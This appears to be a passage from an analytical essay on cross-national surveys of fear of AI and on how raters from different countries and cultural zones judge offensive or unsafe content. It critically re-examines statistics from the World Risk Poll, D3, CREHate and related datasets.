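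A better test would measure worldviews within each country and check whether the same outlook goes with the same fears. Kahan's questions about welfare cheats and the women's movement would need rewriting first. Flanders and Nungsari come closest to this test because they compared people within the same country. Faith in science went with a favourable view of AI in most of their profiles, but the same difference in faith had an effect ranging from about 5 to 17 percentage points. Secular thinking went with a more favourable view among moderate secular people, and possibly a less favourable one among active members of civic associations. If that reversal holds up, it is stronger evidence against a theory of fixed worldviews than any gap between nations. AI developers who recruit raters from twenty countries may still get very few egalitarians, or very few hierarchists, unless someone asks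 the raters about their worldviews.

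## What cross-national surveys show about fear and harm

The World Risk Poll is a survey with separate questions about what people fear and what has harmed them. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, has run it every two years since 2019 with the polling company Gallup. People in one country may be more fearful than people in another because their country is more dangerous, so culture could explain only the fear that remains after accounting for the danger.

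### Worry and experienced harm

In 2025, Gallup interviewed 143,459 people aged 15 and over in 140 countries and territories, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). Most national samples had about 1,000 people, though China and India had more than 3,000 each. Interviewers visited homes in 93 countries and telephoned people in 46. China was the only country where respondents filled in a web questionnaire.

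The poll covers ten everyday hazards: food, drinking water, violent crime, traffic accidents, work, mental health problems, the air, storms and floods, heatwaves and droughts, and wildfires. For each one, Gallup asked how worried people were that it could cause them serious harm, and whether it had seriously harmed them or someone they knew in the past two years. It turned the answers into two scores from 0 to 100. Someone "very worried" about every hazard gets a worry score of 100, and someone "somewhat worried" about every hazard gets 50. The harm score counts only personal experience, so someone harmed by food and by a flood gets 20.

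Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026) reports that people tend to worry more in countries where more people have suffered harm. Somalia, India, China, Comoros, the Philippines and Chad are exceptions. All six have harm scores of at least 20, compared with a global average of nine, yet people there worry less than people in most other countries. The harms vary by country. In the Philippines, 62 per cent of people reported serious harm from storms or floods, while Comoros stands out for mental health problems, at 38 per cent.

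The results for at least two of the six countries have more ordinary explanations than a culture that takes misfortune calmly. The Chinese respondents came from commercial web panels that people choose to join. They reported harm fairly evenly across all ten hazards, which is odd because in 2019 only 4.9 per cent of Chinese respondents said violence had seriously harmed them or anyone they knew, according to Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot*. Panel members who tick "yes" without much thought would produce an even spread, although Gallup removes the obvious cases. India's place on the list is also doubtful, because its rates of harm range from 10 to 24 per cent and the Foundation describes them as close to the global average.

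Scoring also affects the results slightly, because Gallup asks only people with jobs whether they worry about harm at work and scores everyone else as "not worried". If all workers in two countries are very worried, but everyone has a job in one country and only half of people do in the other, the countries' worry scores will differ by five points for that reason alone.

A bigger difficulty is that respondents decide for themselves what counts as serious harm. The Foundation acknowledges this for harm at work, which can mean an accident, a disease or psychological distress. The harm score is therefore no more objective than the worry score. A farm worker who regards a bad back as part of the job may report neither harm nor worry, while another with an equally bad back may report both. Countries where people set a lower threshold for serious harm will tend to score higher on both measures.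 This could produce some of the link between worry and experience even if every country were equally dangerous.

Even where people agree on what happened, the consequences may differ. In low-income countries, 16 per cent of workers reported recent harm at work and 60 per cent worried about it. In upper-middle-income countries, more workers reported harm (21 per cent) but slightly fewer worried about it (55 per cent). The greater worry in low-income countries may be reasonable, since an injury that means a week of sick leave for one worker can leave another's family without food.

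### Danger, opportunity and translation

In 2019, Gallup asked whether the word "risk" made people think more of opportunity or of danger. Worldwide, 60 per cent chose danger and 21 per cent opportunity, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019). Among people who took the survey in English, 27 per cent chose opportunity, compared with 12 per cent of those who took it in Spanish. The share choosing opportunity was similar in Spain (12 per cent) and Latin America (11 per cent), so the Spanish word itself may suggest danger more strongly than the English one.

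Language can't be the whole explanation. Mainland China and Hong Kong share a written word for risk, but 44 per cent of people in mainland China chose danger, compared with 74 per cent in Hong Kong, according to Vision of Humanity. Recent events probably mattered more in Hong Kong, where 79 per cent of people felt less safe than five years before, compared with under 6 per cent on the mainland. Money also matters. People living comfortably on their income were more likely to think of opportunity (29 per cent) than people who found it very difficult to get by (18 per cent).

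A survey question about "the risks of AI" may sound more alarming in one language than in another. Gallup has an independent reviewer check each translation and requires interviewers to follow the script. These measures prevent mistakes, but they can't ensure that a word and its translation have the same associations.

### Germany and China in 2021

In 2021, Gallup asked 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Gallup described AI to them as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", and the question did not use the word "risk". Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) reports that 39 per cent expected help, 28 per cent expected harm, and 30 per cent had no opinion or did not know. The figures for 2019 were almost the same.

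These results are now dated. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists no question about AI for 2023 or 2025, so the poll cannot show how opinion changed after the release of ChatGPT. The results are still useful for testing explanations because the poll covered many countries that other AI surveys leave out.

The table gives percentages for 2021. The third column shows the share of people who chose neither help nor harm, and the last column shows the share choosing help among those who chose one or the other.

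| | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Any other answer | Help, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70 | 15 | 15 | 82 |
| Japan | 62 | 13 | 25 | 83 |
| Germany | 59 | 20 | 21 | 75 |
| China | 56 | 13 | 31 | 81 |
| Iceland | 48 | 14 | 38 | 77 |
| United States | 32 | 34 | 34 | 48 |
| Eastern Africa | 22 | 51 | 27 | 30 |

German and Chinese respondents were about equally likely to expect AI to help. Germans were somewhat more likely to expect harm, and Chinese respondents were more likely not to take a side. Both were far more optimistic than Americans. These answers do not fit a simple contrast between Western and Asian attitudes.

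The last column also shows how much people who don't take a side affect the ranking. Iceland is 22 points behind South Korea in the first column but only five in the last. If people's willingness to say they have no opinion varies by country, a ranking by optimism partly measures that willingness.

American answers also changed quickly. Vision of Humanity reports that the share of Americans who expected mostly harm fell from 48 per cent in 2019 to 34 per cent in 2021. The news, the pandemic or a detail of the survey may have caused the fall, but American culture can hardly have changed that much in two years.

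### Surveys since ChatGPT

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and finds that more people are concerned than excited about the use of AI. This doesn't show that opinion has become more negative since 2021, because the questions differ. Someone can expect AI to help their country over 20 years and still be more concerned than excited about it today. Comparisons within the survey also need care, because Pew asked Americans about regulators in March and about their feelings towards AI in June, using separate samples. Pew therefore leaves the United States out of some of the analysis.

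A single question about AI in general also hides what people have in mind. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, asked instead about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. They surveyed a representative sample of 500 people in each of 20 countries. Their explanation, which they registered in advance, is that people fear AI in a job when the job seems to need traits that AI seems unable to have:

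mismatch = traits the job needs − traits AI could have

Suppose people in one country rate the need for mercy in a judge at 9 out of 10, people in another rate it at 5, and both rate AI's capacity for mercy at 4. The mismatch is 5 in the first country and 1 in the second, so people in the first should be more afraid of AI judges even though both hold the same opinion of the technology. If people in the first country came to rate AI's capacity at 8, their mismatch would also fall to 1, even though they still wanted the same thing from a judge.

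Dong and colleagues found that people who saw a larger mismatch between what a role requires and what AI can do were more fearful, and that differences between countries in these two ratings predicted differences in fear. Using two ratings is useful because it separates a value (what a judge should be like) from a belief (what AI can do), while a question about help or harm mixes them. But the fear and both ratings are all opinions, and one may shape another. Someone who already dislikes the idea of an AI priest may well say that AI lacks whatever a priest needs.

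### Exposure, religion and familiarity

Many people in poorer countries had little experience of AI in 2021, and this may explain some of their pessimism. Worldwide, 44 per cent of people with internet access expected AI to help, compared with 28 per cent of those without it. In Eastern Africa, only 29 per cent had used the internet in the past month. If Eastern Africans had answered like other people with the same access, the share expecting help would have been:

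0.29 × 44 + 0.71 × 28 ≈ 33 per cent

The real figure was 22 per cent, compared with 39 per cent worldwide. Internet access therefore accounts for about a third of the gap.

Lloyd's Register Foundation also suggests that people are more optimistic in countries that develop the technology, because they gain most from it. That would fit Germany, Japan, South Korea and China, all of which attract heavy investment in AI. It does not fit the United States, which attracts as much as anyone. For Americans, the Foundation points to religion, which 58 per cent of them called important in their daily lives, compared with 31 per cent of people in Northern and Western Europe. Among these religious Americans, 25 per cent expected AI to help, compared with 43 per cent of other Americans. If Americans were only as religious as those Europeans, and each group kept its opinions, the share expecting help would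 be:

0.31 × 25 + 0.69 × 43 ≈ 37 per cent

That is about five points above the actual figure of 32 per cent, but still well below the European figure of 48. Religion might then account for a little under a third of the gap, if it causes the difference. The Foundation found that religious people were less optimistic even among those with internet access and higher education, so lack of schooling doesn't explain the link. Of the explanations so far, religion is the one most people would call cultural.

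Familiarity is harder to test because people have to rate their own. In Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026), 39 per cent of people in India said they knew a lot about AI tools, as did 32 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 27 per cent in Nigeria. The figure was 9 per cent in Germany, 8 per cent in the United States and 4 per cent in Japan. It seems more likely that people in India and Japan mean different things by "a lot" than that Indians are ten times as likely to know a lot about AI. Even if the figures are accurate, familiarity is a poor explanation for the earlier optimism in Japan.

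People within a country can also have different things to fear. In Norway, Denmark and Sweden, which were among the most optimistic countries in 2021, people who had experienced discrimination because of their race, nationality, skin colour or sex were more likely to expect harm from AI. In Sweden, 21 per cent of them expected harm, compared with 11 per cent of other people. Someone whom employers have turned away because of their skin colour has more reason to worry about automated hiring, even if they share the values of other Swedes.

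### Political regime and online samples

In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) argue that a country's political system matters for AI acceptance. They compared national averages from an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. Another team conducted the survey for the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. On average, people in more democratic countries accepted AI less. The table shows the results after Kiss and Rosa-García added other differences between countries to their model.

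| In the model | Variance between countries explained (%) | Change in acceptance per extra point of democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy only | 49 | −0.13 |
| Democracy, income, age, sex and education | 78 | −0.07 |
| Democracy and AI literacy | 88 | −0.03 |
| All of these | 92 | −0.05 |

Most of the effect of democracy disappears once the model includes the other factors. Five extra points on the democracy score then lower acceptance and perceived trustworthiness by only an estimated 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The remaining effect on trust in AI is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

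The 92 per cent figure needs some discounting before it is taken to mean that almost nothing is left for culture to explain. The full model has eleven predictors for 47 countries, and eleven columns of random numbers would explain about 24 per cent of the variance on average. The usual correction for this lowers the figure only slightly, to about 89 per cent. A more serious problem is that the measure of AI literacy includes people's ratings of their own ability. If people in one country tend to choose high numbers on any scale, they will rate both themselves and AI generously, and their style of answering will look like an effect of literacy.

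Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions by officials may mind opaque decisions by machines less. Trust in government may also matter. They cite a study of eight European countries in which people in flawed democracies trusted government bodies more, and viewed AI more favourably, than people in full democracies. Some respondents may also be wary of criticising the authorities. Gallup could not ask people in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and several other states how much their government cares about them, and people who avoid that subject may also avoid criticising a technology their government promotes.

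The link with democracy is hard to reconcile with the 2021 poll. Of the ten countries where optimists outnumbered pessimists by the widest margin, nine were democracies: South Korea, Japan, Finland, Sweden, Germany, Norway, Estonia, Denmark and Iceland. Opinion in rich democracies may have become less favourable since, or people may answer a question about accepting AI differently from one about its effects over 20 years. The discrepancy could also come from the online samples, which miss people who don't use the internet. In 2021, only 31 per cent of people in Southern Asia and 27 per cent in Central and Western Africa had used the internet in the past month, and people without internet access were much less optimistic about AI. Online surveys therefore tend to make poorer countries, many of which have low democracy scores, look more favourable to AI than they are.

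Polls that use random samples have a different weakness, because many of the people selected may not take part. In the 2025 World Risk Poll, the median response rate was 73 per cent in Southern Africa, where interviewers visited homes, and 3 per cent in Northern and Western Europe, where they telephoned. Gallup can weight the Europeans who took part to match the population by age and sex, but it can't know whether they are unusually anxious or trusting of strangers.

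Kiss and Rosa-García tried one cultural measure, an index of individualism and collectivism, and it made little difference to the link between democracy and acceptance. They warn that the index is missing for some of their countries and that the gaps are not random. The test is therefore weak evidence that culture doesn't matter, and it covers only one dimension of culture.

### Uncertainty avoidance in Europe

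Another of Hofstede's dimensions, uncertainty avoidance, seems more relevant to AI. It measures how threatened people in a country feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI*, compared the scores of ten European countries with the answers that 7,855 of their residents gave to a European Union survey in November 2019. The scores run from 23 in Denmark to 93 in Poland. People in countries with higher scores were more likely to worry that AI would leave nobody to complain to, or that it would be unclear who was responsible for an accident, but they were no more likely to worry about discrimination.

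The evidence for even these two effects is weak. Before adjustment, the correlation between a country's score and each concern was about 0.02, which accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the variance. The effects were larger in models that also included each country's type of media system, but those models explained only about 2 per cent of the variance in people's concerns.

The model groups the ten countries by media system into five pairs, such as Denmark and Sweden, and gives each pair its own baseline, so the estimate depends only on differences within pairs. Ireland and the United Kingdom have the same score, so they contribute nothing to the estimate. The largest differences in score are between Poland and the Czech Republic, at 19 points, and between France and Italy, at 11. A finding about European culture therefore depends heavily on whether Poles worry more than Czechs and the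 French more than Italians, and those neighbours differ in many other ways.

The answers about regulation don't fit the idea very well either. People in countries with higher scores were no more likely to want government regulation of AI, though one might expect people who dislike uncertainty to want firm public rules. People in those countries were also more likely to think the industry could deal with the ethical issues itself.

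### What is left for culture

None of these surveys isolates the effect of culture. Religion is the best candidate for a cultural explanation and could account for about five points of the gap between Americans and Europeans. Fixed national character is an unlikely explanation, because Germany's results were close to China's and American opinion changed quickly. Some differences remain unexplained, such as the 11 points in Eastern Africa that internet access does not account for. Poverty, fear for jobs or the wording of the question could all have contributed to these differences, so it would be a mistake to attribute them to culture just because nobody has measured their cause.

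How people feel about AI in general is also weak evidence of which harms they would put first. In the data that Wilczek and colleagues used, Europeans who chose one of the three concerns were slightly less likely to choose either of the others. The question's design may have encouraged people to pick only a few, but the pattern shows no sign of a single underlying fear, which would have made those who worried about discrimination more likely to worry about accountability too. People in two countries with the same optimism score could still want very different things from a safety filter, and ratings of particular comments or images are better evidence of those differences.

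Priorities also depend on what else people have to fear. In 2019, Gallup asked people to name the greatest risks to their safety in their own words. About half of Norwegians mentioned the roads, although Norway had only 2.7 road deaths per 100,000 people a year. In Madagascar, where the rate was 28.6, only 3 per cent did. Lloyd's Register Foundation thinks that poverty and other urgent problems crowd out concern about traffic in poor countries. Politics can also limit which answers are recorded. In 2025, Gallup left politics and corruption off the list of codes for this question in Saudi Arabia because the subject was too sensitive, so the results there could not record fear of the government.

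## How people in different countries rate the same content

People in different countries may rate the same content differently because they have different values, or because they use the rating scale differently or miss a joke. Small panels of raters also often disagree by chance.

### Fines for 66 kinds of content

For *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. They wrote a scenario for each of 66 kinds of content that social media platforms prohibit. One scenario was seeing a Facebook post that calls people from a certain country insects. The survey was professionally translated into each country's main language. Respondents said how much they would fine the person who posted the content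 and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter any amount, including zero.

Ratings in amounts of money show differences that an ordinary scale compresses. When Americans rated how upsetting each kind of content was on a five-point scale, the averages ranged from 2.48 for clickbait to 4.68 for child exploitation imagery, which is less than twice as high. When the ratings were in money, child exploitation imagery scored almost 15 times as high as clickbait.

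Some people entered absurd fines, including one of 100 quadrillion, so Jiang and colleagues capped the highest 5 per cent of answers, then rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000. After rescaling, someone whose fines ranged from 1 to 2 dollars looks the same as someone whose fines ranged from 1,000 to 2,000. The results therefore show which harms people in each country rank highest, but not whether Egyptians find online content more harmful overall than Brazilians do.

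For each category, the table below gives the median rank of its content in the countries that ranked it highest and lowest. Ranks run from 1 (most severe) to 66 (least severe).

| Category | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | United States, 5.5 | Egypt, 18.5 |
| Financial harm, such as fraud | Vietnam, 15 | Egypt, 22 |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | Egypt, 15 | Turkey, 42 |
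| Sexual content | Egypt, 21.5 | Vietnam, 43.5 |
| Violence | United States, 23 | Philippines, 46 |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | Vietnam, 23 | Egypt, 48.5 |
| Self-harm | Indonesia, 23.5 | Vietnam, 40.5 |

People in different countries broadly agreed about financial harm and harm to vulnerable groups. They also agreed about clickbait, which ranked last in six countries and second to last in Vietnam and Egypt. But people who agreed about a category could still disagree about specific content within it. The rankings of content that sexualises minors and content showing self-injury each differed by as much as 45 places between countries. The largest gap was 43 places for marijuana sales, 39 for voter fraud and 36 for firearm sales. In all, the rankings of 18 of the 66 kinds of content differed by at least 33 places, half the length of the list.

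Chance accounts for some of these gaps. Each respondent saw only half of the scenarios, which left about 100 ratings per kind of content in each country. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 150,000 on the rescaled range, the average of 100 answers has a standard error of 15,000. In the middle of the American list, neighbouring kinds of content are about 2,200 apart, so an error of 15,000 moves an item about seven places. With similar errors in all eight countries, chance alone would put about 20 places between an item's highest and lowest ranks. A gap of 45 is well beyond that, but a gap of 20 is weak evidence of a cultural difference. Chance could also help explain why countries disagreed most about content in the middle of the list, because an item at the top or bottom can move in only one direction.

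The national rankings were fairly similar. Correlations between pairs of countries ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines (1 would mean identical rankings). Brazil's ranking was closer to the United States' (0.88) than to the Philippines' (0.81), even though Brazil and the Philippines share a cultural zone on the World Values Survey map. The map is therefore an unreliable guide to which harms people put first.

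Jiang and colleagues decline to explain the national differences, because a careless explanation could stigmatise whole countries. They also warn that platforms wrote the categories largely from an American point of view. The rankings therefore could not include a harm that Indonesians or Egyptians recognise but the platforms have never named.

### Offensiveness in 21 countries

In D3, a study of offensive comments by Davani and colleagues, each participant rated 40 comments from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("extremely offensive"). The researchers chose half of the comments because earlier raters had tended to disagree about them, and another 40 per cent because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. The amount of disagreement in D3 is therefore a poor guide to how often people disagree about ordinary online text.

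Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). They were lowest, at 0.80, in Oceania and in a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The regional differences persisted after Davani and colleagues allowed for age, sex or social status. Half of the participants had read a definition of extremely offensive language. Reading it narrowed the regional differences but did not remove them, which suggests that clearer instructions can make raters more consistent but not interchangeable.

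Ratings varied much more between individuals than between countries or regions. Individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variance, compared with 2.9 per cent for countries and 0.7 per cent for regions. Some of the individual variance presumably comes from habits such as avoiding the ends of a scale, rather than from differences in values.

Davani and colleagues tested whether moral concerns explained the regional differences by running a mediation analysis on the raters' answers to the moral foundations questionnaire. The analysis checks whether people in different regions score differently on a moral concern, and whether that concern still predicts their ratings once the model includes region. Of the six foundations, Care (avoiding physical and emotional damage to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination) showed this pattern.

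The effects were small. People whose Care score was one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for Purity the difference was 0.05. Average ratings in the Arab countries and Oceania are 0.39 points apart. Care alone could produce that gap only if average Care scores in the two regions differed by nearly three points on a 1-to-5 scale, but Care scores vary less between regions than scores on the other foundations.

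The estimates for Care do not fully support Davani and colleagues' conclusion that people's own morals matter more than those of their country. A one-point rise in a country's average Care score went with ratings 0.27 points higher, almost twice the individual effect. This result was not statistically significant, but with only 21 national averages, even a substantial effect could easily fall short of significance. The variance figures are better evidence that individuals matter more than countries, but they do not show whether morality is the reason.

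A companion paper, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), gives further reason for doubt. It sorted the same raters into six groups by their moral values. If moral values shaped ratings more than region did, people should agree more within these groups than within regions. Raters agreed with one another significantly more than with outsiders in six of the eight regions, but in only one of the six moral groups. Even within regions, agreement was very low, at 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither region nor moral outlook helps much to predict how someone will rate a comment.

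Raters can also give a comment the same label for different reasons. One of the most divisive comments was a complaint about transgender athletes and students that included the line "This is what feminism gets you in society". Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa and the two Asian regions did not. Some Egyptian raters may have objected to the mention of transgender people, while some Canadian raters may have objected to the contempt for them. A developer who sees only the label can't tell which group a filter should satisfy.

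Chinese participants gave the lowest ratings of all, averaging below 0.6. Two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50 years old, a much larger share than in any other country, and it is unclear whether their ratings reflect norms in China or an unusual group of recruits. People in countries culturally closer to the United States rated comments significantly lower only when the Chinese ratings were excluded. The regional differences remain with or without the Chinese ratings.

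Davani and colleagues also compared their raters with Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores the toxicity of text. Its scores were closest to the majority view in Latin America and the Arab countries, perhaps because much of the crowd workforce that labels data lives in the Global South. The comparison is only approximate because the tool was trained to detect toxicity, which overlaps with offensiveness but is not the same thing.

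### One language in five countries

The survey by Jiang and colleagues depends on translation, and many of the D3 raters were reading a second language. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) reduced both problems by recruiting people who had spent most of their lives in Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom or the United States. Five people from each country judged whether each of 1,580 English posts was hate speech, and the majority view became that country's label for the post. The comment about Uganda comes from the resulting dataset, CREHate.

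The five countries' labels all matched for only 56.2 per cent of the posts, but most of this disagreement has nothing to do with nationality. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 people who had rated each post, ignoring their countries. These groups' labels matched about 81 per cent of the time, only about two percentage points more than the average of 78.8 per cent for labels from two different countries.

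Some pairs of countries differed more than this average suggests. Labels from Singapore and South Africa matched for 74.0 per cent of posts, well below the figure for the random groups, while those from Australia and the United Kingdom matched for 83.7 per cent. So people who share a language can still label posts differently by country, but how much they differ depends heavily on the pair of countries.

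Even then, the differences between countries may have causes other than values. Lee and colleagues recruited the Singaporeans through a different platform from everyone else, and raters in Singapore and in South Africa agreed with their compatriots less than raters in the other countries did. If a panel's members often disagree, its majority label depends partly on chance and will match other countries' labels less often.

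Two of the researchers also examined a sample of 400 posts that raters from different countries had disagreed on. They attributed 44 per cent of the disagreements to ambiguity and about 38 per cent to subjectivity, such as personal bias on a divisive topic. Sarcasm was the most common single reason. A South African rater who takes a British joke literally may rate it differently from British raters but have the same idea of harm. The researchers inferred these reasons from the posts without asking the raters, so the percentages are rough.

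### What a rater's cultural zone adds

Saakyan and colleagues looked for the same effect across many kinds of content. Their eight datasets include D3, CREHate and the ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected, along with judgments of chatbot conversations, AI-generated images and other hate speech. Simply comparing average ratings by country could mislead, because one country's raters may have seen worse content or happened to include several harsh judges. They therefore used a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of raters and items together. For ratings on a scale, the basic version is:

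rating = overall average + rater effect + item effect + remainder

The rater effect is how far above or below average a person tends to rate everything. The item effect is how far above or below average people tend to rate an item. Suppose the overall average is 1.0, a rater usually scores content 0.5 above average, and a comment is usually rated 0.8 above average. The model predicts a rating of 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. If the rater gives the comment a 3, the remainder is 0.7, which could reflect this person's reaction to this comment or a slip.

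Saakyan and colleagues then added terms for age, sex and, where they had the data, ethnicity. In another version they added terms for the rater's cultural zone, and in a third they added both. If people from one zone tend to give higher ratings, the zone term accounts for part of what the basic model treated as individual harshness, so the variance of the rater effects falls. The table shows the percentage decrease.

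| Dataset | What people rated | Zone added to basic model | Zone added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| D3 | Offensiveness of comments | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Severity (Jiang and colleagues) | Kinds of harmful content | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| DIVE | Safety of AI-generated images | 2.6 | −0.3 |
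| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Adding the zone to a model that already included demographics significantly improved its predictions in six of the eight datasets, all except DIVE and NLPositionality. The zone reduced rater variance by an average of 4.6 per cent when added to demographics, only slightly less than the 5.1 per cent when used alone.

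CulturalFrames has a large effect on those averages, which fall to about 3.2 and 2.7 per cent without it. It is also the hardest dataset to interpret. Raters from each country judged a different set of images, so the model can't cleanly separate harsher raters from more stereotyped images.

Missing information about ethnicity may also exaggerate the effect of culture. In DIVE, which recorded ethnicity, a rater's cultural zone improved the model on its own but added nothing once demographics were included. D3 did not record ethnicity, so ethnic differences may explain some of the effect it attributes to cultural zone. The two would be hard to separate anyway, because ethnic groups often have their own cultures.

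These percentages refer only to differences between raters, which make up about 22 per cent of the total variance in D3's ratings. Most of the rest comes from differences between comments and from residual variance. Cultural zone accounts for about 5 per cent of that 22 per cent, or roughly 1 per cent of the total. Even an effect that small is easy to detect with more than 139,000 ratings.

Regional differences can change many labels even when they explain only a small share of the variance in ratings. D3 raters in the African-Islamic zone scored comments 0.30 points higher on average than raters in the English-speaking zone, while those in the Confucian zone scored them 0.19 points lower. A developer who removes every comment above a fixed score would get different results from the African-Islamic and Confucian groups, especially for comments near that score.

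Demographic differences in ratings can also vary by culture. In D3, women rated comments 0.26 points higher than men did in the English-speaking zone, but 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. A developer who assumed from American data that women are generally more sensitive to offence would be wrong about the Confucian raters. D3 was the only dataset with clear evidence of such interactions, but it was also the only one whose researchers had balanced age and sex within the cultural zones. The other datasets may have been unable to reveal these interactions.

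### Scoring one comment by hand

Developers usually need to know which items a narrow pool of raters would mislabel, and the variance figures don't identify these items. Saakyan and colleagues therefore designed a score to find culturally sensitive items, which are items that raters from exactly one cultural quadrant would probably judge unsafe. A quadrant counts for an item only if at least three of its raters judged it and those raters included more than one sex, more than one age group and, where the data allowed, more than one ethnicity.

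The comment about the Roman Catholic Church, which divided quadrant I (secular and self-expression) from quadrant IV (traditional and self-expression), shows how the score works. For each quadrant, the method estimates θ, the share of all potential raters there who would call the comment unsafe. It begins with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k unsafe votes from n raters, the estimate becomes a Beta distribution:

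θ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The next step is to find H, the probability that θ is above one half, meaning that a majority in the quadrant would call the comment unsafe. For quadrant I, with no unsafe votes out of eight, the distribution is Beta(1, 9), whose density is 9(1 − θ)⁸. The area under that curve between ½ and 1 is:

H(I) = (½)⁹ = 1/512

For quadrant IV, with five unsafe votes out of five, the distribution is Beta(6, 1), whose density is 6θ⁵. The corresponding area is:

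H(IV) = 1 − (½)⁶ = 63/64

The sensitivity score for quadrant IV multiplies the probability that its majority would object by the probability that quadrant I's would not:

S(IV) = 63/64 × 511/512 ≈ 0.98

Saakyan and colleagues flag an item when one quadrant's score is above 0.5, so this comment passes easily.

The true score may be lower, because the calculation must include every quadrant with enough raters. Nearly all D3 comments also had enough raters from quadrant III (traditional and survival), but the published example includes votes only from quadrants I and IV. If three of ten raters in quadrant III had objected, the probability of an unsafe majority there would be about 0.11, and the score would fall to 0.98 × 0.89 ≈ 0.87. Only about three of the 4,453 D3 comments with enough ratings scored above 0.95, so the comment about the Church is either one of the clearest cases in the dataset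 or less clear than it appears from the thirteen published votes.

### How much of the 10 per cent is chance

The method flagged 13.9 per cent of items in DIVE, 13.1 per cent in DICES-990, 11.1 per cent in CREHate and 10.9 per cent in D3. It flagged 3.0 per cent in the Severity data and one of the nine usable items in NLPositionality. The average is about 10.5 per cent, and Saakyan and colleagues conclude that a culturally narrow pool of raters could miss roughly this share of items. The average excludes CulturalFrames and PRISM because people from different quadrants had not rated the same items in those datasets.

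The average rate falls steeply as the threshold rises, to 8.0 per cent when an item needs a score above 0.6, 3.4 per cent at 0.7 and 0.4 per cent at 0.9. Very small panels help explain this. When two of three raters in a quadrant object, the probability that a majority of the whole quadrant would object is 11/16, or about 0.69. If the other quadrants clearly consider the item safe, those two raters are enough to flag it at 0.5 but not at 0.7.

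Small panels can produce such flags without any cultural difference. The table shows how often the method would flag an item if two panels of five came from the same population, so that members of both were equally likely to object.

| Share of the population that objects | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 7% |
| 20% | 9% | 1% |

The observed averages, 10.5 per cent and the stricter 3.4 per cent, are within these ranges, so neither is convincing evidence of cultural disagreement by itself. Some of the flags may still be correct, because many real panels were larger than five and a dataset also contains items on which nearly everyone agrees. A better test would shuffle the raters among the quadrants many times, recalculate the scores each time and see how far the real rate exceeds the shuffled one. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for CREHate, and most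 of the apparent disagreement between countries turned out to be ordinary disagreement between small panels.

DICES-990 is stronger evidence, because each conversation had about 52 ratings on average, from people in the United States and India. With that many ratings, chance produces few flags except on items where opinion is almost evenly divided. Even at the 0.7 threshold, 7.5 per cent of the conversations were flagged. But all of the ratings came from only 119 people, so a few unusually strict or lenient raters could have affected many conversations. Comparing two countries also can't show that the quadrants are the right way to group people.

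The quadrants in CREHate are even closer to being single countries. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are all in quadrant I, and the other two quadrants have one country each, and therefore five raters each. The raters who saw little wrong with the comment about Uganda were five people from one country, too few to establish the view of everyone whose society is secular and concerned with survival.

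The score also treats the quadrants as independent. Suppose 20 raters across three quadrants all object to a threat, but none of the three raters in the fourth does. The method puts the probability of an unsafe majority in the fourth quadrant at 1/16, without using the other 20 votes. People everywhere tend to object to some of the same content, so those votes are evidence that the three raters may be unusual. A model that used them would move the quadrants' estimates closer together and probably lower many sensitivity scores.

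The way people use a rating scale can also look like cultural sensitivity. For D3, Saakyan and colleagues counted every answer above "not offensive at all" as unsafe, because they wanted to miss as little harmful content as possible. By this standard, a majority in quadrant III would probably object to about 60 per cent of the comments, compared with 48 per cent in quadrant I. Quadrant III also accounted for 289 of the 485 flagged comments. Some people there may see harm that others miss, and some may just be more willing to choose the second-lowest option on the scale.

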